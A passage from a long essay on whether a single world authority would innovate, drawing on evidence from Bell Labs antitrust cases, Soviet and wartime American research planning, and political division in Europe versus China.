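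*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) explains why Bell supported so much basic science. When it founded the laboratories in 1925, nobody knew which branch of science would solve the problems of electric communication, but Bell was so large that it could expect almost any result to be useful somewhere in its system. This fits Schumpeter's claim about ability and Arrow's remark that a large company can insure itself against failed projects.

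Bell also differed from an ordinary monopolist because regulators allowed it a set return on its investment, so replacing one of its own products probably cost it less than it would have cost the monopolist in the example. Although Bell was a monopoly, some of its research came from rivalry between countries. During the Second World War it took on about a thousand military projects, including work on radar and on machines for scrambling messages, and it later ran one of the main American nuclear weapons laboratories.

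Bell also kept a lot of technology to itself. The US government sued in 1949, accusing it of shutting competitors out of the equipment market, partly by refusing to license patents. The 1956 settlement made Bell license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge, which was 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. After lobbying by the Department of Defense, the government left the company intact, so researchers can study the effect of opening the patents separately from that of a breakup.

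Watzinger and colleagues compared 4,533 of the Bell patents with 70,180 others from the same years and technical fields that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954. Then Bell offered to license its patents, and other companies began to cite them more often. Over the first five years, the increase was 17% overall, 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, and only about 6% among large, old companies.

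None of the increase came in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by other firms, so a newcomer with free access to the technology still had no customers. In the final version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again report a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit and Bell's licensing with allowing the independent semiconductor industry "to really get started". He also pointed to people who left Bell, such as William Shockley, who started his own company in Palo Alto.

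The government broke up the Bell System in 1984, separating the local telephone companies from the rest. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patenting in Bell's fields with patenting in similar fields where Bell had not been active. Patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19% relative to the similar fields (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). Bell's own patents fell by 24%, although the number of its most important ones did not, and other companies more than made up the difference.

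Invention in Bell's fields also became more varied after the breakup, which is the more interesting result for open-endedness. Patent offices sort inventions into narrow categories, and the number of categories with at least one new patent grew by about 8.9% more in Bell's fields than in the comparison fields. The wording of the patents also became less similar to that of earlier ones. Watzinger and Schnitzer repeated the analysis for the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil and found that patenting in oil technologies rose by 14.9%.

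Patents are an imperfect measure here because they don't capture discoveries like information theory and early radio astronomy, which also came from Bell Labs, so the study could miss a loss of basic science after 1984. But it is good evidence that a brilliant monopolist can still hold back total innovation, because the inventions that outsiders would have made don't appear in the monopolist's record. In both cases, a government with power over the monopolist imposed the remedy. A singleton could do this to companies within its borders, but nobody would have that power over the singleton itself.

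### What the agency would lose, and what it would want

A singleton's government would have no competitor and might not aim for profit. How the replacement effect applies to it therefore depends on what it could lose by innovating.

Arrow's limit on the effect doesn't apply to a ruler who mainly wants to stay in power. A monopolist can lose no more than its old profits, which a valuable enough invention makes up for. A ruler could lose its position, for example by allowing a communication network that it can't monitor. Suppose the invention in the example is worth 130 to the ruler and costs 50, for a net benefit of 80, and the ruler values its position at 10,000. The ruler would refuse the invention if it expected the invention to raise its chance of being overthrown by more than 0.8 percentage points. Rulers with rivals have also suppressed new ideas, but they risked falling behind a neighbour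 that didn't.

An agency that valued discovery or its citizens' welfare would want to innovate even without a threat from rivals. Arrow observed that universities, governments and private individuals did most basic research in his time, and that both the researchers and their funders were motivated by more than money. Many scientists also race each other for credit, as the structural biologists did, and a singleton would not have to end that contest. The agency would still have to get the people doing the work to act on its goals, which is often difficult in large organizations. Soviet factory managers, for example, had their own reasons to avoid new methods.

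A public-spirited agency might also choose to innovate more slowly. *Distributional Competition* (2026) compares firms racing for a breakthrough with a planner who decides how much research they all do, and proves that the racing firms tend to get there earlier. A firm counts taking the prize from a rival as a gain, but the planner doesn't, because the prize only changes hands, so the planner spends less on speeding up research. The delay may be sensible for a single breakthrough, but if each invention makes later ones possible, a planner who ignored the later ones would wait too long every time.

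The agency would struggle to know how much research to pay for. Arrow wrote that, in principle, it should spend until an extra dollar does as much good in research as elsewhere. In practice, he thought the best anyone could hope for was to estimate the return on past research and raise or lower spending accordingly. Under that rule, an agency that had a poor decade through bad luck would cut its budget, and with less research it would probably make fewer discoveries in the next decade too. Without rivals, it would have no other country's results to help it notice the mistake.

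If an artificial system were in charge, its builders might be able to make it care about discovery rather than its own position. But they would first have to define discovery, because a system rewarded for producing unfamiliar things could fill its archives with the sort of noise the TerraLingua agents produced in their high-novelty conditions.

A system with some other aim would still have a reason to innovate, because better technology helps with most goals, but it could lose that reason once it met its goal. A system whose purpose was to supply everyone with cheap energy might produce major inventions for a century and then have no use for more.

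## What planned innovation achieved in the Soviet Union and in wartime America

The Soviet state owned the country's laboratories and nearly all its factories for about sixty years, making it the longest test of how well one agency can innovate when it runs a whole economy. The United States ran a shorter test during the Second World War, when the government paid universities and companies to develop weapons and medicines. Soviet civilian industry produced few new things. Soviet weapons designers and the American wartime programmes did far better, although they also followed government priorities.

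### Why Soviet factories avoided new products

Oskar Lange expected socialist firms to innovate freely. Schroeder (1989) explains in *The Implementation and Integration of Innovations in Soviet-Type Economies* that Lange thought the replacement effect would disappear because these firms would have no motive to hold back an invention to protect the value of their old equipment. Soviet officials also claimed that planning would avoid duplicated research and spread results quickly.

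Lange's argument gave little weight to the factory manager's position. *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (Berliner 1976) starts from that position and examines how prices, decision rules, incentives and organization affected managers' choices. Berliner's evidence came from Soviet newspapers, journals and manuals published in the decade after 1965. Michael Kaser noted in a review of the book that Berliner apparently interviewed no former Soviet employees, whose views might have changed some of his conclusions.

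Schroeder, drawing partly on Berliner, describes how managers' bonuses worked. Missing a factory's output target even slightly brought a heavy penalty, while meeting it earned a sizeable bonus and exceeding it earned little more. New machinery stopped production for a while, and more radical changes were likely to stop it for longer. If the change succeeded, planners raised the next target to match, a practice economists call the ratchet.

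Suppose a factory manager earns 1,000 roubles in each quarter that the factory meets its target, plus 10 roubles for each percentage point above it. A new process would raise output by 10%, but installing it brings a 50% chance of missing the target in the first quarter, which costs the manager 500 roubles on average. The higher output then earns the manager an extra 100 roubles in each of the three remaining quarters. At the end of the year the planners raise the target by 10%, and the extra pay stops. The factory produces 10% more, but the manager is on average 200 roubles worse off. If the target had stayed the same, the manager would have recovered the loss after five quarters of higher output.

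In a market, stagnant firms risk being forced out, a threat Berliner called the "invisible foot" by analogy with Adam Smith's invisible hand. A Soviet factory that never changed faced almost no such danger, because planners allocated its products to buyers who had little alternative and banks covered its losses. Virtually no Soviet factory ever closed, according to Berliner (1992), in *Reconstructing the Soviet Planned Economy*.

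Soviet engineers with better ideas couldn't start their own firms to challenge the old ones. When Mikhail Gorbachev's government legalized small cooperatives in the late 1980s, they employed about 4.5 million people within a few years, despite hostile officials and a suspicious public. So the country had not lacked people willing to start businesses.

Soviet planners pressed factories for new products and allowed high prices for them, so managers made minor changes to old products and reclassified them as new. A genuinely new product was often less profitable than an old one, because the old one's price had been set when it cost more to make.

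Soviet law also adopted something close to Arrow's remedy for the underfunding of research. The state paid for research, and inventors received a modest fee but no exclusive rights to their inventions. Lebedenko (2024), in *Open innovation under authoritarianism*, argues that Soviet legal institutions created an open and highly coordinated system of innovation within the country's borders, which made rapid industrialization possible. That may be right for the decades when the country was catching up, but free access to an invention achieves little if factory managers have no reason to use it.

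Organizations also shared knowledge poorly. Research institutes belonged to separate industrial ministries and had little contact with the factories that would make their designs. Cocks (1978) quotes Berliner's view that this separation was part of the explanation, and adds that Soviet science administrators increasingly recognized the problem. Soviet innovations typically took more than twice as long to reach production as Western ones.

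The government knew about the managers' incentives too. According to Michigan State University's *Liberman Proposal*, the economist Evsei Liberman proposed in 1962 giving factories fewer binding targets and linking bonuses to profit. Major reforms followed in 1965, 1968, 1973 and 1979, but Schroeder writes that those of the 1960s kept the assumption that the centre had to manage innovation. Planners later tried to remove the ratchet by extending the plan period to five years. Linz's *Ratchet Effect* explains that this failed because bonuses still depended mainly on annual output and managers still relied on other factories for supplies.

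### Kornai's list

*Innovation and Dynamism*, by the economist János Kornai, lists civilian innovations since the Russian Revolution that he considered revolutionary, from the tea bag to the microprocessor. For each one, he recorded the country and company that first introduced it. American companies introduced most of them, and companies in other capitalist countries introduced nearly all the rest. Kornai concluded that capitalism had produced every revolutionary new product for civilian use, and that socialism had at most developed new military ones.

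"Every" is too strong, because the Soviet Union built a large synthetic-rubber industry in the early 1930s, before Germany or the United States did. The list also depends on Kornai's judgement of what counts as revolutionary, and he was already a well-known critic of socialism when he made it. It also leaves out achievements that weren't marketed products, such as the 1959 Soviet trials of the oral polio vaccine, which gave an American invention to millions of people and helped establish that it was safe.

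The list records who first sold a product, not who made the discovery behind it. The Soviet physicists Nikolay Basov and Aleksandr Prokhorov shared the 1964 Nobel Prize with the American Charles Townes for work that led to the laser. Their work is a reason to distrust the list as a measure of Soviet science, but it supports Kornai's claim about industry, since others were better at turning such work into products.

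The planned economies were also poorer than the countries that dominate the list. Capitalist Portugal and Greece contributed little to modern consumer technology either, so part of the difference probably reflects wealth rather than ownership. Accounting for wealth would narrow the gap but seems unlikely to close it, because the socialist countries included one of the world's largest communities of scientists.

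### High spending and modest results

Schroeder reports that the Soviet Union spent a large share of its national product on research compared with countries at a similar level of development, so neglect of research does not explain its lack of inventions. Yet output per worker in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, relative to the major Western economies, fell from about 56% in 1960 to about half in 1987.

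Berliner's 1992 chapter gives a less negative assessment. Soviet labour productivity in 1975 was 58% of the American level, but Soviet workers had less equipment. Adjusted for that difference, their productivity was, by one estimate, about 73% of what a capitalist country with the same equipment would achieve.

Berliner and Schroeder also differ in how they describe a study of Soviet technology by engineers and economists at the University of Birmingham, who compared industries including steel, chemicals and computers. Berliner reports that the study found a Soviet lag in most fields but no evidence that it widened between 1956 and 1976. Schroeder reports that the gap had clearly widened in computers, electronics and advanced chemicals. Both accounts fit an economy that could keep up in established industries and did worst where technology was changing fastest.

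Other evidence suggests that the planners were better at allocating resources than at creating new products. The blog Nintil quotes an account of several studies that estimated how much the Soviet economy lost by sending materials and workers to the wrong firms. One found that a perfect reallocation would have raised output by only 3% to 4%, and the highest estimate was 10%. These studies measure how well an economy uses its existing inputs and methods, so they can't count products that nobody developed.

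Counts of inventions were a poor guide to progress. The Soviet Union became a world leader in registered invention applications while officials judged inventors largely by the number of applications. In *Innovation under central planning*, Frieling (2021) compared patents with later productivity growth in 16 East German sectors between 1950 and 1989 and found no significant relationship, though with so few sectors the study could have missed a weak one.

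Weak innovation may not explain the whole Soviet slowdown. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, attribute the relative decline mainly to the difficulty of replacing workers with machines. The Soviet Union kept adding capital, but each addition raised output by less. Better technology might have eased that difficulty, but growth figures alone can't show how much of the decline came from a failure to invent.

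### Why Soviet weapons were better

Soviet weapons designers worked for the same government and often met the highest international standards. The MiG-15 fighter outclassed most of the aircraft it met over Korea in 1950. Soviet engineers launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into orbit in 1961.

Much of this work came from rival design bureaus. A bureau was a team of engineers, usually known by the name of its chief, that designed aircraft or missiles and built prototypes for other factories to produce in quantity. The government could assign an important aircraft to several bureaus at once. In the late 1940s the Mikoyan-Gurevich, Lavochkin and Yakovlev bureaus each built a jet fighter with swept-back wings. After testing the prototypes, the government ordered the MiG-15 and a smaller number of Lavochkin's fighters, then settled on the MiG. Unlike a civilian factory,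 a bureau could also cease to exist. In 1960 the government gave the bomber designer Vladimir Myasishchev's bureau to a rival, Vladimir Chelomei.

Weapons makers also had first claim on scarce materials and skilled staff. A civilian manager might reject a design because it needed an alloy that the plan didn't provide, whereas a missile designer could usually get the alloy. The military therefore owed some of its success to resources that civilian industry had to do without.

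The armed forces kept inspectors in the factories who could reject defective equipment, a power that few other Soviet customers had. The ministries that made weapons also made most of the country's television sets, some of which became notorious for catching fire. Capable engineers and well-supplied factories were evidently not enough to produce good consumer products when buyers had no alternative.

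Foreign enemies gave Soviet planners a standard they couldn't adjust. A ministry could lower a production target or reclassify an old radio as new, but it couldn't change the speed of an American bomber. If Soviet fighters were too slow to catch it, the generals would demand an explanation.

Rival bureaus could also waste effort. In 1964 the government approved a plan for Sergei Korolev's bureau to land a cosmonaut on the Moon and a separate plan for Chelomei's to send one around it. Korolev also fell out with the country's leading engine designer, Valentin Glushko, and had to get engines for his rocket elsewhere. The rocket failed in all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. The Americans reached the Moon first with a more centralized programme, in which a single agency directed many contractors, though they also had far more money.

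### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

In 1941 President Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), under the engineer Vannevar Bush, to apply science to war. The office ran hardly any laboratories itself. Its committees of scientists asked the armed forces what they needed, chose which problems to tackle and looked for people who could solve them. The office then signed contracts with those people's universities or companies to cover the research costs. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020) reports that it signed over 2,200 contracts worth about $7.4 billion in today's money, an average of a little over $3 million each.

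American wartime contracting differed from Soviet practice in who held the knowledge and who could use it afterwards. The contractors were independent organizations with their own staff and plans. Many could also patent what they invented under a contract, as long as the government could use the invention.

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) uses data on all the inventions the office funded. It compares combinations of place and technology, such as electronics around Boston, by the share of their wartime invention that came from the contracts. Where that share was larger, patenting grew more after the war. Employment and the founding of high-technology companies also increased, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s, more than two decades after the office closed. Gross and Sampat think the growth sustained itself as inventors and companies attracted others in the same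 field.

The office favoured places that were already strong, so some of them might have grown quickly anyway. Comparing each cluster with its own earlier record reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Cold War spending may also explain some of the growth, since it went to many of the same universities and companies. And growth in Boston doesn't prove that the country invented more, because some of the scientists there would otherwise have worked elsewhere. The study is much stronger evidence that a burst of public funding can change where and in which fields invention happens for a generation.

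Wartime research also had unplanned results. Raytheon made the tubes that generate radar waves, and one of its engineers, Percy Spencer, realized that the waves could cook food. The company began selling microwave ovens in the late 1940s. Edward Purcell, one of the physicists whose work on nuclear spin led to magnetic resonance imaging, had spent the war working on radar. The government had paid for the wartime research, but companies and universities chose what to do with the results.

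### Several routes to the bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, had to produce enough fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the fissile type, uranium-235, and it is chemically almost identical to the rest. The alternative was plutonium, which has to be made in a nuclear reactor.

In May 1942, when the work was still under Bush's office, a committee considered five methods. Three would use uranium-235's slightly lower weight to separate it, by forcing uranium gas through porous barriers, bending beams of charged uranium atoms with magnets, or spinning the gas in a centrifuge. The other two would make plutonium in different kinds of reactor. The committee could not tell which method would work best and feared that Germany was ahead, so it recommended developing all five.

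The project then narrowed the list as results came in, much as Arrow recommended. It dropped the centrifuge late in 1942 after engineering difficulties, and kept the second kind of reactor only as a small-scale backup. In the dollars of the time, it spent about half a billion on each of the two remaining separation plants and nearly $400 million on making plutonium.

A sixth method came from outside the committee's list. The US Navy had been funding the physicist Philip Abelson's attempt to separate uranium by heating it in long vertical pipes. In 1944, when the two main plants were in difficulty, the project quickly built a plant to use his method. It enriched uranium only slightly, but this gave the other plants better starting material and probably saved days or weeks. The project had this option only because a separate part of the government had funded work that the main programme had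 left out.

Keeping alternatives under study also saved the plutonium bomb. The first plan was to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944 tests showed that plutonium made in a large reactor would start reacting too early for this to work. The project switched to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium, and used it in the Nagasaki bomb. A small group had been studying implosion since 1943, when it looked less promising than the gun design.

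The American project was probably right to drop the centrifuge in 1942, since it needed results within a few years. After the war the Soviet Union developed a better version with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists, and centrifuges later became the standard way to enrich uranium. Continuing the work on a large scale took another state with its own budget and its own reasons to want uranium.

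### Where plans worked

The successful programmes had a goal that engineers could describe and test before they reached it. In 1942 nobody knew how to separate uranium isotopes on a large scale, but anyone with the right instrument could measure how much uranium-235 a sample contained. The success of a fighter or a satellite was similarly easy to judge. The planners funded several approaches, and the threat from their enemies gave them reason to check the results honestly.

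Consumer products were harder for planners, because nobody could measure demand for a product that didn't exist yet. American companies learned that people wanted computers at home by selling crude machines to hobbyists, some of whom then wrote programs that gave other people a reason to buy one. A Soviet ministry could have run such a trial, but it would have gained little if the machine succeeded, and the hobbyists could not have started their own companies.

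The atomic bomb was an impressive solution to a known problem, but it is weak evidence about whether the same organization would have found problems worth solving. The best evidence that the wartime effort produced lasting novelty comes from its by-products, which depended on a society that let others use the results without the planners' permission.

### Every planner had rivals

The Soviet and wartime American governments both had foreign powers to copy and to fear, so their records can't show how well a planner would do alone.

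Copying was important even in the Soviet Union's strongest industries. The MiG-15's engine was based on a British one that Rolls-Royce had sold to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, followed the American plutonium design, which spies had supplied. The Soviet Union's first strategic bomber after the war was a copy of the American B-29. *Selling the Russians the Rope?* examines American worries in the 1970s that technology exports were still strengthening the Soviet armed forces. Civilian planners borrowed too, and Schroeder describes Soviet innovations as mostly imitations of foreign developments.

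The socialist countries even based the prices at which they traded with one another on world market prices. According to a joke in the Soviet bloc, one country would have to remain capitalist after the world revolution so that everyone else would know what things cost.

Much of the motive for these efforts was fear of rivals. The United States created its wartime research office as it prepared for war, and its leaders built several atomic bomb plants at once because they thought Germany might get the bomb first. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress increased spending on science education and created NASA. A singleton could copy the contracts, the parallel routes and the competing bureaus, but it would need another reason to spend so heavily and to accept bad news about its own designs.

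Foreign rivals also made Soviet planning look worse than it might have without them. American estimates put defence at about 15% of Soviet national output in the early 1980s, and Easterly and Fischer found tentative evidence that this burden contributed to the Soviet economic decline. A world government with no enemies could have moved defence engineers and materials to civilian work. Soviet experience suggests that these extra resources would have achieved little without better incentives for managers and more choice for customers, but no country has tested planning without foreign rivals.

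Soviet leaders also learned that something was wrong by comparing their country with its rivals. Berliner argues that they began the reforms of the 1980s because they were convinced that their country would keep falling behind the rest of the world, not because of hungry crowds or economic collapse. In 1985 output was still reasonably stable, bread was cheap and nobody lost their job. If every country had been run on Soviet lines, the leaders would have had no rivals to compare their own with.

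## Does a single veto stop innovation? Divided Europe and imperial China

Foreign countries gave Soviet leaders something to compare their own country with. Neighbours can also shelter people and ideas that a government has rejected. An inventor refused by one ruler can try another, but under a single authority one refusal might end the project. Many historians and economists have used this difference to help explain why modern industry began in Europe, which had many states, rather than in China, which often had a single emperor.

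In *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* (2005), the economic historian Joel Mokyr traces the argument to the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. In Mokyr's account, Hume thought that small neighbouring states help learning by "stopping the progress of authority as well as that of power", because an opinion fashionable in one state can be challenged in the next. Kant thought that any state that let its civilization slacken would lose power to the others. Unlike Kant's argument, Hume's doesn't require the states to be rivals, only to judge ideas independently.

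### Columbus and the Ming fleets

Popular accounts usually illustrate the argument with two stories about ships. In the first, Christopher Columbus asked one European ruler after another to pay for a westward voyage to Asia until one agreed. Historians accept this outline. John II of Portugal turned Columbus down in the mid-1480s, and Columbus's brother looked for support in England and France. Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain agreed in 1492, after their advisers had rejected the plan.

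The advisers had good reasons to reject Columbus's plan. He put Japan about 2,400 nautical miles west of the Canary Islands, and the real distance is more than 10,000. Nobody involved knew that a continent lay in between. His case shows how a second opinion can let a badly reasoned project go ahead and find something nobody was looking for. A united Europe might still have found the Americas, since a Portuguese fleet on its way to India reached Brazil in 1500.

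The second story is about China. Between 1405 and 1433, Ming emperors sent the admiral Zheng He on seven expeditions, some of which reached East Africa. The first carried about 27,000 people, compared with about 90 on Columbus's first voyage. Then the court stopped the expeditions, and in popular versions it also destroyed the ships and the records. The geographer Jared Diamond drew the general lesson that in China "a decision by one despot could and repeatedly did halt innovation".

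Historians agree that the court ended the voyages and that nobody else in China could have continued them on that scale. But the fleets mostly followed routes that merchants already knew, and their main purpose was to display the emperor's power and bring back tribute. The voyages were very expensive, and the court faced Mongol armies in the north. The claim about the records rests on later accounts of one official, who may have hidden or burned them in the 1470s.

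Zheng He's voyages had also begun with one emperor's decision, so central power made them possible as well as ending them. A better example of a harmful veto is the Ming ban on private overseas trade, because it applied to people using their own money. The first Ming emperor imposed it in 1371, a generation before the voyages, and the court relaxed it only in 1567. Even this ban was far from fully effective, because smugglers ignored it on a large scale.

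### Many states and one audience

Mokyr shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for work on what sustained growth requires. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he argues that Europe between 1500 and 1700 combined political division with a single community of scholars, and that it needed both.

Political division made it hard to suppress an idea everywhere. *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment* (Mokyr, 2017) gives the example of the Jesuits, who wanted to suppress Copernican astronomy but could not impose their will north of the Alps. Europe's rulers were not unusually tolerant, and Philipp Melanchthon, a leader of the Protestant Reformation, wanted wise rulers to restrain people like Copernicus. But Catholics and Protestants could not act together, and Catholic powers quarrelled among themselves. The Roots of Progress, a blog, quotes Mokyr's point that the authorities could not even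 agree on who the heretics were.

The Republic of Letters was a community of scholars who wrote to one another across borders and judged one another's work, so a scholar's reputation didn't depend on one court. A good reputation could also bring better job offers. In 1666 both Louis XIV of France and the king of Poland tried to hire the Florentine mathematician Vincenzo Viviani, and the Grand Duke of Tuscany appointed him court mathematician to keep him.

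Without the network, each state might have had to rediscover what its neighbours already knew. Mokyr writes that under a single empire "there would not be enough competition". He favours an intermediate arrangement, in which ideas circulate over a much larger area than any ruler controls. The partly connected groups of students in Montpellier were in a similar position, except that an experimenter kept them apart, whereas nobody had planned the arrangement in Europe.

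Mokyr's 2005 paper describes ten thinkers who benefited from Europe's political division. In 1723 the Prussian king ordered the philosopher Christian Wolff to leave Prussia within 48 hours or be hanged. Wolff found a post in Marburg, and the next king invited him back in 1740. Pierre Bayle lost his position when the French authorities closed his Protestant university, and he continued his work in Rotterdam. When the public hangman in Paris burned one of his books, the publicity brought it more readers.

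Moving did not always protect dissenters. Michael Servetus, who denied the Trinity, escaped from a Catholic prison in France, but Protestant Geneva burned him in 1553. Giordano Bruno lived in several countries before he returned to Italy, where Venice handed him over to Rome, and the Church had him executed in 1600. Moving protects a dissenter only if the place of refuge disagrees with the persecutor or at least refuses to cooperate.

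Ten chosen cases can't show how often exit mattered, so Mokyr also collected data on 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750. He reasoned that if scholars moved partly to escape persecution, they should have moved less as persecution declined. Those born between 1500 and 1550 moved an average of 4.8 times, compared with 3.9 for those born in the next half-century and between 3.3 and 3.6 for later generations.

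The decline fits his account, but it is weak evidence for it. The count includes moves within a country, and most scholars moved to study or earn a living. Germans moved more often than the French, as one might expect in a more divided country, but Italians, whose country was also divided, moved less than average. The data also include only a handful of people born outside Europe, so they can't show whether Chinese scholars moved less.

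### Why Europe stayed divided

If Europe was divided because its people were already unusually inventive or independent, its division may not have caused its inventiveness. Studies of why Europe and China developed differently help with this problem.

Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, tested Diamond's suggestion that mountains and coastlines kept Europe divided. Critics had objected that China is the more mountainous of the two. The researchers built a simulation:

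1. Divide the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each 28 kilometres in radius, and treat each one as an independent state in 1000 BCE.
2. In every five-year period, let neighbouring hexagons come into conflict at random. Fertile land attracts more conflict.
3. If the hexagons belong to different states, work out the chance that each side wins. State i beats state j with probability Yᵢ/(Yᵢ + Yⱼ) × 1/(1 + d), where Y is the productivity of all the land a state holds and d measures how difficult the terrain and climate are. The winner takes one hexagon.
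4. Let border hexagons sometimes break away, especially from large states.
5. Stop after 500 periods, in the year 1500.

Suppose one state's land is three times as productive as another's. On flat land with a mild climate, d is 0, so the more productive state wins 75% of their wars and the less productive one wins 25%. In very rugged country, where d is 2, the more productive state wins only 25% and the less productive one about 8%. In the remaining two thirds of wars, the border does not move.

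The researchers ran the model 30 times. By the end, China was unified under one state, while Europe still had several medium-sized ones. The researchers then removed parts of the geography to find out which mattered.

| What the model includes | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles to conquest and real differences in farmland | Unites | Stays divided |
| Obstacles, but equally productive land everywhere | Unites | Stays divided |
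| Real farmland, but no obstacles | Unites early | Unites a few centuries later |
| Neither | Unites at about the same pace as Europe | Unites at about the same pace as China |

So the location of mountains mattered more than their number. China's mountains lie mostly in the south and west, away from a large fertile plain in the north from which one state could conquer the rest of China, whereas Europe's mountains separate several productive regions.

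The model is less reliable elsewhere. It put large empires in sub-Saharan Africa and Argentina, where none existed, until the researchers adjusted it for disease and the slow spread of maize. It also leaves out any effect of division on economic growth, so it bears only indirectly on the veto argument. If geography alone could divide Europe, the division did not have to come from a special European love of freedom. But geography may also have helped Europe's economy in other ways, such as by giving it a long coastline for trade.

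Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, emphasize military threats as a different cause of China's unity and Europe's division. China faced repeated attacks from nomads on its northern border, and a large state could pay for a defence that small ones could not. Europe faced smaller threats from several directions, which separate states could handle locally. In Chinese records, each additional nomadic attack per decade is associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point higher chance of unification in the long run.

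In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Scheidel argues that the permanent disappearance of the Roman Empire made modern development possible. He asks how much of history would have to change to produce a second empire as large and lasting. According to Koyama's review of the book, *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (2021), Scheidel thinks a great deal would have to change. By the time of Louis XIV and Napoleon, the other powers joined forces against anyone who came close to building such an empire.

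Mokyr is less sure that Europe's openness was safe. *Mokyr on Enlightenment* (2017) quotes his view that "fairly minor rewrites of history" could have given Europe a Catholic regime hostile to new ideas. The two positions are compatible, because separate states could all have enforced the same doctrine without an emperor.

Scheidel and Mokyr also differ about whether political division or cultural unity mattered more. A review from the Cato Institute quotes Scheidel's judgement that competition between divided powers may have mattered even more than Europe's cultural unity. He gives military competition much of the credit for new institutions. If he is right, a singleton would lack this competition and could not easily replace it. Mokyr's mechanism requires only separate jurisdictions that fail to coordinate, which a singleton might imitate.

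### What division cost

Europe's wars were frequent and expensive. The Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648 devastated whole regions, and Mokyr accepts that some conflicts may have wiped out any benefit from division. In 1750 European states collected an average of 58 grams of silver per person in taxes, mostly to pay for war, while the Chinese government collected about 12. Ko and colleagues conclude that unity served China better in peacetime, since it avoided wasteful competition and allowed faster population growth.

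But China's disasters, though rarer, were worse. Ko and colleagues count five wars before 1750 that killed more than five million people in China, and two in Europe, but these figures are very rough. China's population fell by about 30 million during the Mongol conquest in the thirteenth century. When skills exist mainly in people's heads and hands, a collapse on that scale destroys techniques as well as lives. In 1127, for example, invaders captured the Chinese capital and carried off its water-driven astronomical clock, and Chinese engineers could not build another that worked as well.

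This gives division a second possible advantage, unrelated to vetoes, because separate states are less likely to all collapse at once. But a singleton would have no foreign invaders, and printed or digital copies make modern knowledge much harder to lose.

### Song China and other divided regions

The clock dates from the Song dynasty, whose record is the best historical evidence that a large united state can be inventive. From 960 to 1127 the dynasty ruled most of China's farming regions, which had perhaps 100 million people by the end. Chinese craftsmen invented movable type in the 1040s, an official military manual recorded formulas for gunpowder, sailors began to steer by magnetic compass, and the government issued paper money. The historian Eric Jones thought that China came close to industrializing in the fourteenth century, before falling behind for good.

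But the Song had powerful neighbours. It recognized the emperor of the Liao state to its north as an equal in 1005, and sent him silver and silk every year to keep the peace. After it lost the north in 1127, China was divided again, and Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues classify the Southern Song period that followed as one of fragmentation. War with its neighbours hastened the development of gunpowder weapons. So Song inventions aren't evidence of what a state without rivals would invent.

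The Song period is better evidence on whether innovators need to be able to leave for a rival state. Song scholars and craftsmen rarely moved to neighbouring states, and China's most famous inventions of the period did not depend on anyone doing so. A tolerant central government seems to have been enough for a time. Later dynasties were less tolerant. In the 1770s and 1780s the Qianlong emperor had officials search the whole country for offensive books, and they destroyed thousands of titles. Most of the banned books were political, but *Tiangong Kaiwu*, an illustrated encyclopedia of Chinese crafts from 1637, also almost disappeared in China, perhaps partly because of censorship. Chinese readers recovered it in the twentieth century from editions printed in Japan.

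Division did not reliably bring industry either. Ko and colleagues count 37 states in Europe in the year 600 and 114 by 1300, so Europe had been divided for centuries before its scientific revolution. India was divided for much of its history, and Southeast Asia had many small states. Mokyr answers that India and Africa lacked a shared intellectual community.

The Islamic world is harder for Mokyr to explain. By the eleventh century it had many rival courts, and its scholars shared Arabic as a common language. The physician and philosopher Avicenna moved from court to court for much of his life, as Paracelsus did in Europe five centuries later. The result was some of the best science and medicine of the Middle Ages, but no industrial revolution. So even Mokyr's combination of political division and a shared scholarly culture was not enough by itself.

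Mokyr argues that innovation needed people able to build inventions as well as political division. Leonardo da Vinci's machines stayed on paper partly because nobody had the materials or skills to make them, while eighteenth-century Britain had many excellent clockmakers and ironworkers. In *Two Paths to Prosperity* (2025), written with Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini, he gives more weight to how people cooperated. Europeans formed guilds, universities and self-governing towns with people they weren't related to, while the Chinese relied more on clans. A single world order could also contain many guilds, universities and self-governing towns.

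### How much one ban would cost

Suppose an invention needs results from ten earlier lines of work, and a world authority has banned one line in ten at random. The chance that all ten are available is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If ten states each independently banned one line in ten instead, almost every line would survive in at least one state.

The loss is much smaller if inventors can find another route. Suppose each of the ten lines has one equally good substitute. The invention is then out of reach only if the authority has banned both a line and its substitute, and there is about a 90% chance that it has not done this for any of the ten. A single veto therefore does the most damage to work that has no substitute, and it may be that neither the authority nor the inventors know in advance which work that is.

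Both assumptions about bans are too simple. A real authority would ban whatever threatened it, so the banned subjects would cluster, and someone working near one might find most useful lines of research banned too. States don't choose their bans independently either. If ten governments follow the same church or experts, their bans amount to a single veto.

### Could one order guarantee a way out?

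European thinkers benefited from being able to leave and to have someone else judge their work afresh. Wolff could do both without leaving the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of German states under one emperor. He moved from one member state to another, and the emperor was too weak to stop either state from deciding for itself.

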